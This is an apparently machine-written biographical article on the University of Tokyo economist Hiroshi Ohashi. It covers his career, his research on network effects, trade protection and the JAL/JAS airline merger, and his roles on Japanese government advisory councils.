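# Hiroshi Ohashi: the career of a University of Tokyo industrial-organization economist

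## Who is Hiroshi Ohashi, and what academic posts has he held?

Hiroshi Ohashi (大橋弘) is a Japanese economist. He is a professor in the University of Tokyo's Graduate School of Economics and one of the university's vice presidents. He studies how firms compete and how government intervention affects markets. He earned his doctorate in the United States, taught for three years in Canada and has worked in Tokyo since 2003. He ran the university's school of public policy from 2020 to 2022, and has also advised Japanese ministries and the country's competition authority.

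His field is industrial organization, the branch of economics that studies how firms compete, set prices and gain market power. Market power is the ability to keep a price high without losing too many customers to a rival. A typical question is why a seat costs more on a route that one airline flies than on a similar route that three airlines fly. Weaker competition may explain part of the gap, but a route with few passengers also costs more per passenger to run, so the economist has to separate the two effects.

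Competition policy consists of the laws and official actions that stop firms from restricting competition, such as the rules on cartels, monopolies and mergers. If the only two supermarket chains in a town want to merge, the competition authority has to judge whether shoppers would pay more. It can forbid the deal, or allow it on condition that the new company sells some of its stores. The authority bases its judgment on price forecasts from industrial organization, which is why many economists, including Ohashi, work on both subjects.

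Ohashi's English faculty page at the University of Tokyo, *OHASHI, Hiroshi*, lists a third interest, the economics of policy making, and industries including video games, steel, airlines, electricity, digital platforms and AI governance. The university's Japanese page for him, *大橋 弘*, adds health policy, particularly the official fee schedule for medical care.

### From Tokyo to Vancouver and back

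The Japanese page also has the most complete dated record of his career. Ohashi graduated in economics from the University of Tokyo in March 1993 and finished a master's degree at its Graduate School of Economics in March 1995. He received a PhD in economics from Northwestern University in June 2000. Several shorter profiles omit the master's degree, which leaves an apparent seven-year gap between his first degree and his doctorate.

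In July 2000, a month after his doctorate, he became an assistant professor in the business school of the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver, where he stayed until 2003. In 2001, a European association of industrial economists gave him its essay prize for young economists. UBC's business school took the name Sauder School of Business in the year he left, and his University of Tokyo profile uses that name. His profile at the Research Institute of Economy, Trade and Industry (RIETI), a policy research institute linked to Japan's economy ministry, uses the earlier name, the Faculty of Commerce and Business Administration.

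He returned to the University of Tokyo in June 2003 as an associate professor in the Graduate School of Economics. In Japanese, the university gives his rank in both Vancouver and Tokyo as *jokyōju* (助教授), literally "assistant professor", but Japanese universities used that word for the rank just below full professor. The Tokyo post was therefore a step up from the Canadian one, and the English page lists him as "Assistant Professor" for 2000 and "Associate Professor" for 2003.

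In April 2007 his title changed again, to *junkyōju* (准教授). This was a renaming, although it looks like a promotion in the list. An amendment to the School Education Act, the national law on schools and universities, replaced the rank of *jokyōju* with *junkyōju* across the country that month. The art historian Akira Akiyama's title changed in the same way in 2007, according to his career list in the University of Tokyo's *令和5年度役員等の紹介* (2023), a gazette article introducing that year's senior officers.

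Two further records of Ohashi's career fit this reading. The National Institute of Informatics' *Ohashi Hiroshi*, his entry in the national database of research grants, lists him as *jokyōju* up to 2006 and *junkyōju* from 2007, and it already translates the older title as "Associate Professor". The University of Tokyo's *令和4年度役員等の紹介* (2022), the equivalent gazette article from a year earlier, includes a short career list for him that goes from the 2003 appointment to the professorship, with no entry for 2007.

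Ohashi became a full professor in April 2012, after almost nine years as an associate professor. He still holds the post, and the National Institute of Informatics lists the Graduate School of Economics as his affiliation for 2026.

### The Graduate School of Public Policy

Ohashi's administrative career began in a different part of the university, the Graduate School of Public Policy (GraSPP), which teaches law, politics and economics to people who expect to work on public problems. The University of Tokyo dates the school's founding to April 2004, the month the university itself changed from part of the state into a national university corporation with its own board.

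Formally, GraSPP consists of a research division, to which the teachers belong, and an education division, to which the students belong. One person heads both. In April 2026 the university dropped the word *renkei* (連携, "cooperation") from the research division's formal name. The school's everyday Japanese name, 公共政策大学院, did not change.

RIETI lists Ohashi as vice dean of GraSPP from 2018 to 2020. He became dean in April 2020 and, according to a 2022 University of Tokyo record, kept his chair in economics while dean.

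He wrote about the experience in a short greeting in the same gazette. He described public policy as a field where the social sciences meet science and technology, and said GraSPP had offered it to international students and working adults as well as Japanese students. Over the two years, he was struck by how hard it is to treat the school's three main disciplines, law, politics and economics, as one. He wrote that they differ widely in how they judge whether a student has learned the material. He attributed this to standards that teachers within each discipline come to share, rather than to strict or lenient individuals.

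In the greeting, written in April 2022, Ohashi used the past tense to say that he had served as dean for two years, which puts the end of his term in that spring. The dates "from 2000 to 2022", which also circulate, are wrong because GraSPP did not exist in 2000 and Ohashi was moving from Northwestern to Vancouver that summer. The year 2000 is evidently a slip for 2020.

RIETI's profile of Ohashi gives the correct starting year for his deanship but no end date, so it reads as if he were still dean. Its list of research projects includes one that began in June 2023, more than a year after he left the post, so someone has updated other parts of the profile. According to the University of Tokyo, the political scientist Masaki Taniguchi was dean by April 2026.

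The Japanese faculty page dates his Miyazawa Kenichi memorial prize, from the Fair Trade Association, to 2010, but the English page dates it to December 2012. The English page also lists a prize from the Nikkei newspaper in that month, so the later date may be a copying error.

It is less clear whether he is still a professor at GraSPP. Government committee rosters stop listing his GraSPP title in November 2024, which might mean he had left. However, the school's profile, the University of Tokyo's *大橋 弘*, lists him as a professor with three courses in the 2024 academic year: a basic and a practical course on tourism policy, and one on international transport policy. That year ran from April 2024 to March 2025, so it includes the month the rosters changed. But the profile is not carefully maintained. Its career summary stops at 2012 and omits both his deanship and his vice presidency.

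The grants database lists only the Graduate School of Economics for 2026, but this is little evidence either way. It also listed only economics from 2018 to 2022, when he was vice dean and then dean of GraSPP, so it evidently records just one home department. He probably still holds the GraSPP post and the rosters give a shortened title, but the firmest evidence for this is more than a year old.

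### The vice presidency

Ohashi became a vice president of the University of Tokyo in April 2022. Twenty-four people at the university had "vice president" (副学長) in their Japanese title on April 1, 2026, so the title does not mean second-in-command. These vice presidents fall into three groups with quite different powers.

| Japanese title | The university's English title | What comes with it | Holders, April 2026 |
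|---|---|---|---|
| 理事・副学長 | Executive Vice President | A seat on the Board of Directors | 6 |
| 執行役・副学長 | Executive Director and Vice President | An executive office, without a board seat | 10 |
| 副学長 | Vice President | The title alone | 8, including Ohashi |

The board seat matters most for power over the university as a whole. According to the University of Tokyo's *Executive Members and Advisory Staff* (2025), the president needs the board's approval for the budget, for medium-term goals and annual plans, and for opening or closing a graduate school or faculty. The English titles do not make clear who has a seat. Every director is called an "Executive Vice President", including the chief financial officer, Akira Sugano, whose Japanese title does not include "vice president". An "Executive Director" is not a member of the Board of Directors.

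Ohashi has throughout been a vice president without an executive office. He is listed this way in the gazettes of April 2022 and April 2023, the English list of August 2025 and the overview of April 2026. Some of his colleagues have moved between groups in that time. Atsushi Deguchi, an urban planner, was a vice president without an executive office in April 2023 and had one by August 2025.

Ohashi's first assignment as a vice president, in April 2022, was liaison among the university's humanities and social science units. He had neither a board seat nor an executive office. The year before, the legal sociologist Iwao Sato had handled the same task as an executive officer, along with governance reform, audit and many other duties.

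In his greeting, Ohashi argued that the humanities and social sciences cannot stand apart from society. He pointed to the pandemic, worsening geopolitical conflict and digital technology, which had made large amounts of data easy to obtain. He thought new methods often start when somebody brings in a view from another field, and he wondered whether scholars in the humanities and social sciences could start projects attractive enough that scientists would want to join. He called this a difficult theme and said he hoped to approach it with some experiments, drawing on his own research.

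A year later the university added a second, more commercial task, and in April 2023 it listed his portfolio as "industry-academia co-creation" (産学協創) together with the humanities and social science liaison. The university uses "co-creation" for broad partnerships in which it and a company agree on a common vision and then build research projects around it, rather than contracts for a single piece of research. Shinobu Yoshimura, who stepped down that spring after six years as the vice president for this work, named Hitachi, NEC, Daikin and Kubota among the partners and admitted that it had not been easy to get professors and companies to see the point of it. Ohashi had already contributed to one of these partnerships, writing a section on digital platforms for a 2018 book from the joint laboratory of Hitachi and the university.

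Ohashi shared this area with colleagues from all three groups on the 2023 list. Atsushi Tsuda, a marine biologist and board member, had overall charge of relations with society and industry. Toshiya Watanabe, an executive officer, handled industry-academia collaboration. Ohashi and Deguchi, who held only the title of vice president at the time, each handled part of the co-creation work.

The lists of August 2025 and April 2026 give names and titles but not portfolios, so they do not show whether Ohashi kept both tasks. In the 2026 overview, five of the eight vice presidents who are not on the board also head a unit of the university. Shuichi Sakai, for example, heads the library, and the economist Takeo Hoshi heads Tokyo College, an institute for advanced study. Ohashi heads no unit and has no seat on the Education and Research Council, which brings together the president, the vice presidents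 on the board and the heads of the graduate schools and institutes. The dean of GraSPP does have a seat, so the post Ohashi gave up in 2022 carries a formal say in university-wide academic decisions that his vice presidency does not.

He began his fifth year in the post in April 2026. The next change is likely to come in spring 2027, because President Teruo Fujii's term ends on March 31 of that year. The University of Tokyo's *「世界の誰もが来たくなる大学」へ* (2021) reported that the university formed a new leadership team when Fujii took office in April 2021.

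## What has his research tried to measure, and what did it find?

Much of Ohashi's research asks what would have happened if a company or a government had acted differently. He has asked, for example, whether Sony's Beta video format would have survived if Sony had done everything it could to win early buyers, and whether Harley-Davidson would have recovered without a tariff on Japanese motorcycles. He estimates these counterfactuals with a method called structural estimation, which means fitting an economic model of how buyers and firms behave to data, then running the model under a different policy, price or market structure.

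### How structural estimation works

The economist writes equations for how buyers choose between products and how firms set prices. Fitting these to data on prices, sales and product features gives estimates such as how many customers a firm loses when it raises its price by 1%. The economist then changes one condition, for example by removing a tariff, solves the equations again and compares the new prices and sales with the real ones. Kitano and Ohashi (2007) explain in *Did US Safeguards Resuscitate Harley-Davidson in the 1980s?* that this works only if the estimates would stay the same under the other policy. A rider's taste for large engines, unlike the price of a motorcycle, probably does not depend on the tariff.

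Two problems come up in almost every study of this kind. The first is that good products tend to cost more and still sell well, so a simple comparison makes buyers look indifferent to price. Economists correct for this with an instrument, something that moves the price without changing how much people like the product, such as the yen-dollar exchange rate for Japanese motorcycles. The second is that firms rarely publish what it costs them to make one more unit. Economists infer this from the model by working out which cost would make the observed price the most profitable.

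A counterfactual can depend on a single estimate, as an invented example shows. Suppose two video formats compete in a logit model, a standard model of choice. Each format has a utility, a number for how attractive it is to the average buyer. Its market share is e raised to its utility, divided by the sum of the same term for both formats. If both utilities are zero, each format gets 1/(1+1), or 50%. With a network effect, a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. If a larger user base adds 0.5 to one format's utility, its share rises to e^0.5/(1+e^0.5), about 62%.

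Suppose two makers split a market of 1,000 recorders a year equally and earn $100 profit on each sale, or $50,000 a year each. One maker cuts its price by $50 for the first year, which adds 0.5 to the utility buyers get from its recorder. It sells 622 recorders at $50 profit each and earns $31,100, which is $18,900 less than without the discount. In the second year the price returns to normal, but the maker's larger user base adds the same 0.5. It again sells 622 recorders, now at $100 profit each, and earns an extra $12,200. The same gain in the third year leaves it $5,500 ahead overall.

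If the larger user base added only 0.2, the maker's share would be 55% and it would not come out ahead until the fifth year. If the rival matched the discount, neither would gain a lead. To judge whether an early price cut would have paid off, an economist therefore needs a good estimate of the network effect and a realistic account of how the rival would respond.

### VHS against Beta

Ohashi (2003), in *The Role of Network Effects in the US VCR Market, 1978–1986*, studied the contest between Sony's Beta format and VHS. The network effect was indirect, because VHS owners benefited from other people's VHS recorders mainly through the films available to them. Shops stocked more films in the format when more people owned the recorders. Ohashi assumed that the benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of users, so going from 1 million to 2 million users adds as much as going from 2 million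 to 4 million. Peitz (2025), in *Asymmetric Platform Oligopoly*, cites the paper as an example of this assumption, which is now common in empirical work.

Ohashi found that network effects played a significant role in the contest. In his counterfactual, Beta would likely have dominated the market in 1985 if Sony had introduced its recorders aggressively at the early stage. In reality, the format disappeared in 1989. According to *Case study* (2018), an unsigned blog summary and a weak source, network effects were unimportant at first, because people mainly used their machines to record television, and grew with the video rental business in the early 1980s. It also describes the counterfactual as one in which Sony accepts losses between 1978 and 1981 to build its user base.

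The main published criticism concerns the demand model. In *Measuring Network Effects in a Dynamic Environment*, Gowrisankaran, Park and Rysman (2014) cite Ohashi's paper as an early example of a literature that typically uses static models for durable goods. These models assume that people choose only among the products on sale today, but real buyers could also wait a year for a cheaper recorder and a better choice of films. The three economists also warn that sales of players and films both rise as a new technology spreads, so careless estimation can suggest a network effect where none exists.

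Comparing two formats removes some of this shared growth, but a related problem remains. If VHS had an appeal that the data did not capture, that appeal would have raised both its past and current sales, and the estimated network effect could include it. That estimate would then be too high, as would the estimated payoff from Sony's early push.

Park's *Quantitative Analysis of Network Externalities in Competing Technologies* (2004) also found strong network effects, using a dynamic model of the US market from 1981 to 1988 in which buyers look ahead. The network advantage of VHS explained at least 70.3% to 86.8% of its lead over Beta (measured as the logarithm of relative sales), depending on the year. This supports Ohashi's main finding, but Park also found that in the early 1980s the advantage came mainly from the expected growth of VHS. If so, Sony would have had to persuade people that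 Beta would win as well as sell more machines, though an early lead might have done both.

In *Indirect Network Effects and the Product Cycle* (2004), Ohashi and the economist Matthew Clements studied the same question in the US video game console market from 1994 to 2002. They found that low introductory prices work best early in a console's life, while a wider choice of games matters more later.

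### Export subsidies for steel and a tariff for Harley-Davidson

A government can also support an industry in its early years. One classic argument for doing so is learning by doing. A factory's costs fall as its workers gain experience, so a subsidy that raises output today lowers costs tomorrow. Ohashi (2004) tested this argument on the Japanese steel industry of the 1950s and 1960s in *Learning by Doing, Export Subsidies, and Industry Growth*, published in the *Journal of International Economics* in 2005.

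He estimated a learning rate of more than 20%, which by the usual definition means that the cost of a ton of steel falls by over a fifth each time a company's total past output doubles. In his simulations, the export subsidies had an insignificant effect on the industry's growth, even though such fast learning seems to strengthen the case for subsidies.

This may be partly because, as he also found, little know-how passed from one steelmaker to another, which he thought consistent with the Japanese employment system of the time. If workers rarely change employers, a company keeps most of what it learns, so it has good reason to expand even without a subsidy. The case for a subsidy is stronger when know-how leaks, because rivals then benefit from what a company spent money to learn.

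Elbaum judges industrial policy more favorably. In *A Long, Contingent Path to Comparative Advantage*, he argues that it made an important contribution to Japanese steel between 1900 and 1960, although it was prolonged, flawed and open to political influence. He and Ohashi could both be right, because Elbaum studies six decades and counts trade protection and military demand, as well as subsidies, as industrial policy.

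A study of South Korea is harder to reconcile with the steel result. Choi and Levchenko (2021), in *The Long-Term Effects of Industrial Policy*, found that firms subsidized under the country's heavy and chemical industry drive grew faster than firms that were never subsidized, for 30 years after the subsidies ended. They attribute this to learning by doing combined with financial frictions, meaning that firms could not easily borrow. A firm that expects to learn but cannot finance the early losses may need help that a better-funded firm does not. The steel counterfactual therefore depends on whether Japanese steelmakers could have paid for their own expansion.

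Harley-Davidson had about 5% of the US motorcycle market by the end of 1981. It was close to bankruptcy when the Reagan administration raised the tariff on motorcycles with engines of 700 cc or more from 4.4% to 49.4% in April 1983. The rate then came down in steps over five years. The tariff was a safeguard, a temporary barrier against imports that injure a domestic industry. Safeguards do not require a finding of unfair trade. Harley's sales grew by 10% a year from 1983 to 1990, and the company asked the government to cancel the tariff's last year. The case became famous as a success story for protection.

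Kitano and Ohashi had data on US registrations by model from 1983 to 1987, with prices, engine sizes and weights. Their demand model lets riders differ in their tastes, so someone who wants a heavy touring motorcycle is more likely to switch to a similar one. The logit example above doesn't allow for this, because customers who leave one product spread across the others in proportion to market share.

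They found that few riders saw a large Japanese motorcycle as a replacement for a Harley. A $100 price increase on the Japanese models raised Harley's share by a fraction of 1%. In the simulation, the tariff made large Japanese motorcycles over 20% more expensive in 1983 and cut Japanese sales by 18%, but it explained at most 8% of Harley's recovery. Elsewhere, though, the draft gives the 8% as a share of Harley's total sales, which would mean the tariff accounted for a larger part of the recovery.

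Kitano and Ohashi meant their estimate of how much the tariff helped Harley as an upper limit. They treated every large Japanese motorcycle as paying the full tariff, although some came in under a quota at the old rate, some were already in American warehouses, and some came from Honda and Kawasaki plants in the United States. When they also assumed that the tariff led the Japanese companies to collude, the result for Harley barely changed.

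Improving its motorcycles clearly mattered for Harley. In a second simulation, riders see no difference between a Harley and the average Japanese model, and by the end of the period Harley sells a tenth of what it actually sold. But the tariff raised the profit from improving its models by only about 10%, which weakens any argument that Harley needed protection more for time to improve its products than for higher Japanese prices. The overhaul had also begun in 1981, when managers bought the company from its parent, two years before a tariff that few people expected. The share of defective motorcycles eventually fell from about 50% to under 2%.

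This long-term result is less secure than the short-term one. Nobody outside Harley knew what the new models cost to develop, so Kitano and Ohashi could not tell whether the extra 10% changed the decision. Their model also leaves out banks, so it would miss the benefit if the tariff helped a nearly bankrupt company keep its credit. In the journal version of *Did US Safeguards Resuscitate Harley-Davidson in the 1980s?* (2009), they kept the cautious conclusion that there is "little evidence" that the tariff triggered the restructuring.

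### The Japan Airlines merger

In October 2002 Japan Airlines (JAL) merged with Japan Air System (JAS). Each had about a quarter of Japan's domestic passengers, and their main rival, All Nippon Airways (ANA), had most of the rest. JAL and JAS had competed on 33 routes. ANA also flew on 27 of these, but the merger left only one airline on the other six.

The Japan Fair Trade Commission (JFTC), which enforces the country's Antimonopoly Act, objected at first. It approved the deal in April 2002 after the companies offered to give up nine takeoff and landing slots at Tokyo's crowded Haneda airport for use by new airlines, and to cut normal fares by 10% for at least three years. The fare cut lasted only until June 2003.

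Doi and Ohashi (2015), in *An Airline Merger and its Remedies*, an early version of the study, used monthly data by route and airline from 2000 to 2005. Most merger studies look only at prices. Here each airline also chooses how many flights to run, since passengers value a flight at a convenient time. Leaving out airport charges, an airline's profit on a route is:

(fare − cost per passenger) × passengers − cost per flight × flights

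Raising fares earns an airline more per passenger but drives some passengers away, while adding flights attracts passengers but costs money. Doi and Ohashi estimated that an airline loses 1.85% of its passengers when it raises its fare by 1%, and gains 0.88% when it adds 1% more flights. Without instrumental variables, the estimated fare effect would have been about a twelfth as large.

The merger of JAL and JAS removed a competitor, but it also joined two networks, so the new company could share ground crews and facilities at more airports. On the routes where the two airlines had competed, this lowered the cost per passenger by 3.6% and the cost per flight by 6.1%.

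| Routes | Change in fares | Change in consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|
| JAL, JAS and ANA (27 routes) | −1.0% | +2.1% |
| JAL and JAS only (6 routes) | +1.6% | −1.7% |

Doi and Ohashi found that the merger raised the sum of consumer surplus and airline profits across all domestic routes by 6.8%. Consumer surplus is the difference between what passengers would have been willing to pay and what they paid. Doi and Ohashi also tested whether the remaining airlines began to collude after the merger, and rejected the idea.

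Estimating the merger's effect requires an assumption about what would have happened to JAS without it. JAS had an operating profit of about ¥10 billion a year and interest costs of nearly ¥9 billion. The main scenario assumes JAS would have survived. If it would have gone bankrupt anyway, the merger removed no competitor and looks better for passengers.

The cost savings matter even more. With only pre-merger data and no assumed savings, the model predicts higher fares on every route where the two airlines had competed. The JFTC had to decide without knowing the savings, and company forecasts are an uncertain guide. JAL promised savings of ¥73 billion a year. Doi and Ohashi estimated ¥28 billion from network integration, though they thought this might understate the full gain.

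The fare data are another weak point. Japan had no published figures on actual domestic fares before 2002, so the two economists started from normal fares and applied a typical discount for the number of airlines on the route. The assumed discount therefore changed when a route went from two airlines to one, which may explain part of the measured fare increase on the six routes.

The slots did not help passengers on those six routes. New airlines used them on profitable routes, and none wanted to enter the small markets where competition had disappeared, according to the conference slides *Airline Mergers and Product Quality* (Ohashi and Doi, 2017). The 2015 draft, by contrast, estimated that keeping the fare cut in place would have left even these passengers better off, and it called the early end inappropriate. The published article, *Market structure and product quality* (Doi and Ohashi,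 2019), concluded that the remedies "did little for the merger outcomes". It also found that a model with fixed flight schedules would have overstated the merger's benefits, especially in smaller markets.

Evidence from the United States is less favorable to mergers. *Mergers and Product Quality*, a study of the Delta/Northwest and Continental/United mergers, found that quality fell on routes where the merging airlines had competed and rose where they had not. In the 2015 Japanese estimates, the merged airline's flights increased most on the routes where JAL and JAS had competed. Flight frequency is only one aspect of quality, so the results do not directly contradict each other, but they are a reason not to apply the Japanese finding to other mergers.

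Ohashi has continued to work on mergers. RePEc, an index of economics papers, lists two papers he wrote with Takeshi Fukasawa, one from 2023 on the long-run effects of mergers and their remedies and one from 2025 that deals with investment.

### Energy, medical prices and evidence-based policy

His later work covers markets where the government strongly influences prices. In 2017, he and Keisuke Yoshihara simulated the effect of renewable energy on the Japanese electricity market. In a 2022 paper, he, Daiya Isogawa and Tokunari Anai studied how industrial customers respond to advance notice of high-priced hours. He and Satoshi Myojo studied how subsidies to buyers of solar panels affected the industry's growth and social welfare in a 2018 article.

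In health care, Ohashi has written with Isogawa on medical device prices and with Kohei Nishikawa on incentives to use generic drugs. He and Nishikawa also studied the official price cuts that Japan applies when a drug's market grows beyond expectations, with high blood pressure drugs as a case study.

Ohashi edited *EBPMの経済学* ("The Economics of EBPM"), which the University of Tokyo Press published in 2020. EBPM stands for evidence-based policy making, the practice of choosing and revising policies according to their measured effects. Kitano and Ohashi had drawn a similar lesson from Harley-Davidson: a recovery that coincides with a tariff is not enough evidence that the tariff worked.

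### Prizes

Ohashi has won five prizes, four of them from Japanese organizations. His Japanese page at the University of Tokyo lists the first four below. He won the last in the year he published a book on the economics of competition policy.

| Year | Prize | Awarding body |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Young Economist Essay Prize | European Association for Research in Industrial Economics |
| 2010 | First Miyazawa Kenichi memorial prize | Fair Trade Association |
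| 2012 | Third Enjoji Jiro memorial prize | Nikkei newspaper |
| 2014 | Ninth Ishikawa Prize | Japanese Economic Association |
| 2021 | Nikkei prize for books on economics | Nikkei newspaper |

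## Which government posts has he held?

Alongside his university work, Ohashi has held research appointments at public institutes and sat on councils that advise ministers, where members comment on officials' proposals. He started as an ordinary council member, and by 2025 he was chairing groups on electricity, climate policy and telecommunications.

### Research appointments

His longest connection is with RIETI, the institute linked to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). RIETI lists 12 projects under his name, and several subjects ran for two or more rounds.

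| Subject | Projects | First start and last end |
|---|---|---|
| International firms, trade and market institutions | 1 | July 2007 – March 2011 |
| Trade policy and company behavior | 1 | August 2008 – February 2011 |
| Globalization, innovation and competition policy | 4 | September 2008 – December 2016 |
| New industrial policy | 3 | August 2011 – March 2017 |
| Industrial organization | 2 | January 2018 – September 2022 |
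| Electricity market design and its lessons for Japan | 1 | June 2023 – July 2027 |

The longest gaps between projects lasted eight to ten months, so he has worked with the institute for most of the past two decades.

He has been both a faculty fellow there (a university teacher who does research for the institute) and a program director (someone who oversees a group of related projects). A 2007 biography from JST, a government agency that funds science, mentions the fellowship. A biography on the economics website VoxEU from his time as dean adds the second title, so he had become a program director by spring 2022. JTTRI, a Japanese research institute for transport and tourism, listed both titles as current in June 2023.

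The VoxEU and JTTRI biographies also list him as a chief researcher at the Competition Policy Research Center (CPRC), the research arm of the JFTC. Neither gives a starting date, and the latest evidence that he held the post is JTTRI's biography, from June 2023. The center does not decide cases, so the post gave Ohashi no vote on mergers like that of JAL and JAS.

He held an earlier post at the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), which belongs to the science ministry. JST's 2007 biography lists him as a former "Affiliated Senior Fellow" there but gives no dates, and the later biographies omit the post.

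### How an advisory council works

Ohashi served on the Council of Food, Agriculture and Rural Area Policies, the main council of Japan's agriculture ministry. Japanese ministers planning a new policy often ask such councils for their opinion before the government decides. Members typically include professors, company executives and representatives of unions and consumers. According to the Cabinet Secretariat, the agriculture council dates from January 2001, studies important questions when a minister asks it to, and can give ministers its opinion.

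In 2024 and 2025 the council worked on a new basic plan for food and farming, the first since a 2024 revision of the law behind it. *改正基本法に基づく、初の食料・農業・農村基本計画の策定について* (2025), a magazine article by an agriculture ministry official, describes the steps. The minister asked for the council's opinion on August 29, 2024, and the council's planning division met 12 times. In February 2025 the ministry held public meetings in 11 places and invited comments online. Committees in the two houses of parliament spent ten hours on the subject and passed resolutions on March 25. Two days later the chair gave the minister the council's recommendation, a draft of the whole plan, and the Cabinet adopted the plan on April 11.

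Ohashi sat on both the council and its planning division in October 2024. The official's article does not name him, so it isn't evidence that any part of the plan came from him.

He may have been the chair who delivered the draft. The agriculture ministry's council roster of October 16, 2024 has a circle beside his name, which usually marks the chair. Some METI rosters use a single circle for a deputy and a double circle for the chair, so this is likely but not certain. On the planning division's roster from the same day, the circle is beside another professor, Yasuhiro Nakashima, and Ohashi is an ordinary member. Ohashi had earlier been a member of the council's food industry division.

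People at these meetings have different powers:

- A member (委員) takes part in the discussion and votes on the council's decisions.
- A temporary member (臨時委員) joins for a particular subject and usually votes on that subject only.
- An expert member (専門委員) contributes specialist knowledge to a working group, normally without a vote in the full council.
- An observer speaks for an affected company, industry body or government agency and has no vote.

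The chair has the most control over a meeting. Under the rules of the transport ministry's Transport Policy Council, the members elect one of themselves as chair to direct the council's business and represent it. In June 2025, the ministry announced that the members had re-elected Eiji Hashimoto, the chairman of Nippon Steel.

Even so, a chair depends heavily on the ministry's staff. The minutes of a METI electricity subcommittee from November 18, 2015 are the earliest dated record of Ohashi's work on energy policy. An official opened the meeting, reported that Ohashi would arrive late, and handed over to the chair, Hirotaka Yamauchi. Yamauchi went through the agenda and asked the officials to explain their first document, so the members were responding to material the ministry had prepared.

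This is why a list of seats shows access to policymaking but not influence over it. A member sees proposals early and can question the officials behind them. Showing that Ohashi changed a policy would require minutes in which he asks for a change and a later draft that adopts it. Such minutes often exist. At a March 2020 meeting of the agriculture council, recorded in MAFF's *第36回 食料・農業・農村政策審議会* (2020), an official said the ministry would publish the minutes after members had checked them. Eleven members attended, well above the required third, and nine were absent, so being listed as a member does not prove that someone attended a given meeting.

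One policy can also pass through many bodies. In *Policy Making Process in Japan* (2024), the think tank Climate Integrate examined Japan's national energy plan and the industry, age, sex and stance of council members. The report's supplement lists 15 bodies, and Ohashi has sat on at least two of them.

### The Council for Promotion of Regulatory Reform

Ohashi has served on the Cabinet Office's Council for Promotion of Regulatory Reform, which proposes changes to rules across government, from medical care to farming. He was one of its 19 full members in October 2019, when he was vice dean of GraSPP, and was an expert member by August 2021.

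Four other full members from 2019 made the same move: the health care executive Kanoko Oishi, the energy specialist Sumiko Takeuchi, the consultant Takehiko Nagumo and the labor lawyer Yuichiro Mizumachi. The council was evidently keeping some experienced people in its working groups after their full membership ended, so the move was probably not a demotion.

Later Cabinet Office rosters list Ohashi as one of five expert members in the group on medical care, nursing care and infection control on August 1, 2022, and as one of six in the public-sector group on November 20, 2024. The first group's subject fits his research on drug and medical device prices.

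All five of those colleagues appear in the council's Digital and AI group on November 7, 2025, but Ohashi does not. That group deals with digital government, including at the local level, and removing regulatory obstacles to the use of AI. He may have left the council by then or moved to another of its groups.

### Transport and infrastructure

JTTRI's biography says that Ohashi served on the transport ministry's councils for transport policy and for infrastructure, but the ministry's rosters place him on divisions of these councils. He was not a full member of the infrastructure council in December 2018 or of the Transport Policy Council in June 2025.

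His main seat was on a planning division that the two councils ran jointly. Three rosters list him as an ordinary member of the division, then chaired by the economist Yoshitsugu Kanemoto. None is dated, but the first two also list an executive of JXTG Holdings, an oil company that used that name only from April 2017 to June 2020. A later roster still includes Ohashi, but he is missing from one that was online by May 2024, when the division had a new chair.

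He was also a temporary member of the Transport Policy Council's division on local public transport. Other temporary members included the governor of Fukui prefecture, the mayor of Okayama and the mayor of a small town in Kochi, while railway, bus and taxi representatives attended as observers. He was a member of the ministry's construction industry policy conference too, alongside builders, architects, bankers and a construction union official. The membership lists for both bodies are undated.

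### Posts as chair

Ohashi's more senior posts are in energy, climate policy and telecommunications. The table gives the latest roster for each post. For undated rosters, it gives the month by which the document was online.

| Field | Group | His role | Latest roster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | METI's system-design working group | Chair | Online by May 2025 |
| Carbon pricing | METI's Emissions Trading System Subcommittee | Chair | Online by October 2025 |
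| Climate policy | METI's Global Environment Subcommittee | Chair | Online by July 2026 |
| Telecommunications policy | Telecommunications business policy division | Deputy chair | January 28, 2025 |
| Telecommunications markets | Market Verification Committee | Chair | July 1, 2025 |
| Mobile phones | Expert committee on the mobile market from users' viewpoint | Chair | December 2, 2025 |

### Electricity

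Ohashi was a member of the electricity working group for years before he chaired it. Akihiko Yokoyama, an engineer at the University of Tokyo, chaired its 24th and 51st meetings. By the 101st meeting Ohashi was chair, and the group had ten other members and many observers from power companies, gas companies and the electricity exchange.

The working group reports to a larger METI subcommittee on electricity and gas policy, where Ohashi was still an ordinary member at the 71st meeting. The subcommittee's two expert members came from the Japan Chamber of Commerce and Industry and Keidanren, the country's main business federation. An expert member can therefore be an independent academic on one council and a business representative on another.

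His RIETI project on electricity market design deals with much the same subject as the working group. Ohashi therefore studies market design at an institute linked to METI while chairing the ministry's own discussions of it. This gives him unusually detailed knowledge of the subject, but it also means that his research there is not fully separate from his role as an adviser.

### Carbon pricing and climate policy

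Ohashi's climate posts are on the Industrial Structure Council, METI's main advisory council on industry. Three rosters list him as chair of its Global Environment Subcommittee: a 14-member roster that was online by April 2024, a later one with eight members, and the newest, with nine. All three include business, labor and academic representatives.

He also chaired the Emissions Trading System Subcommittee at its fourth meeting. Under emissions trading, the government gives or sells companies allowances to emit greenhouse gases. A company that emits less than its allowances cover can sell the rest to one whose emissions are more expensive to cut. The subcommittee's nine other members included economists, climate policy specialists, and representatives of the business federation Keidanren and the trade union confederation Rengo. Four other ministries, including finance and environment, sent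 observers.

The system's design is controversial. The environmental group Kiko Network objected in its second set of recommendations on the design, *日本版排出量取引制度の制度設計にあたっての提言２* (2025), that the 2025 law behind the system does not cap the total emissions of the companies it covers. The law also does not specify how their allowances relate to Japan's national climate target.

Suppose a steelmaker receives allowances for two tons of carbon dioxide per ton of steel, a standard known as a benchmark. It can emit 200 tons if it makes 100 tons of steel, and 240 tons if it makes 120. The benchmark rewards cleaner production, but total emissions can still rise with output. A cap would prevent this by fixing the total in advance, for example at 200 tons.

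Parliament had already passed the law without a cap, so that decision was not made by the subcommittee Ohashi chaired. But the rules for allocating allowances could still make the system much stricter or looser. Kiko Network argued that the detailed rules should make the system contribute to the national target. It also wanted the government to set allowances for each site rather than each company, so that individual plants would have to save energy, change fuels or switch to renewable power.

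### Telecommunications

Ohashi has worked with the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which regulates phone and internet companies. An early, undated roster lists him among the ten members of the ministry's Telecommunications Market Verification Conference, who included economists, lawyers and an engineer.

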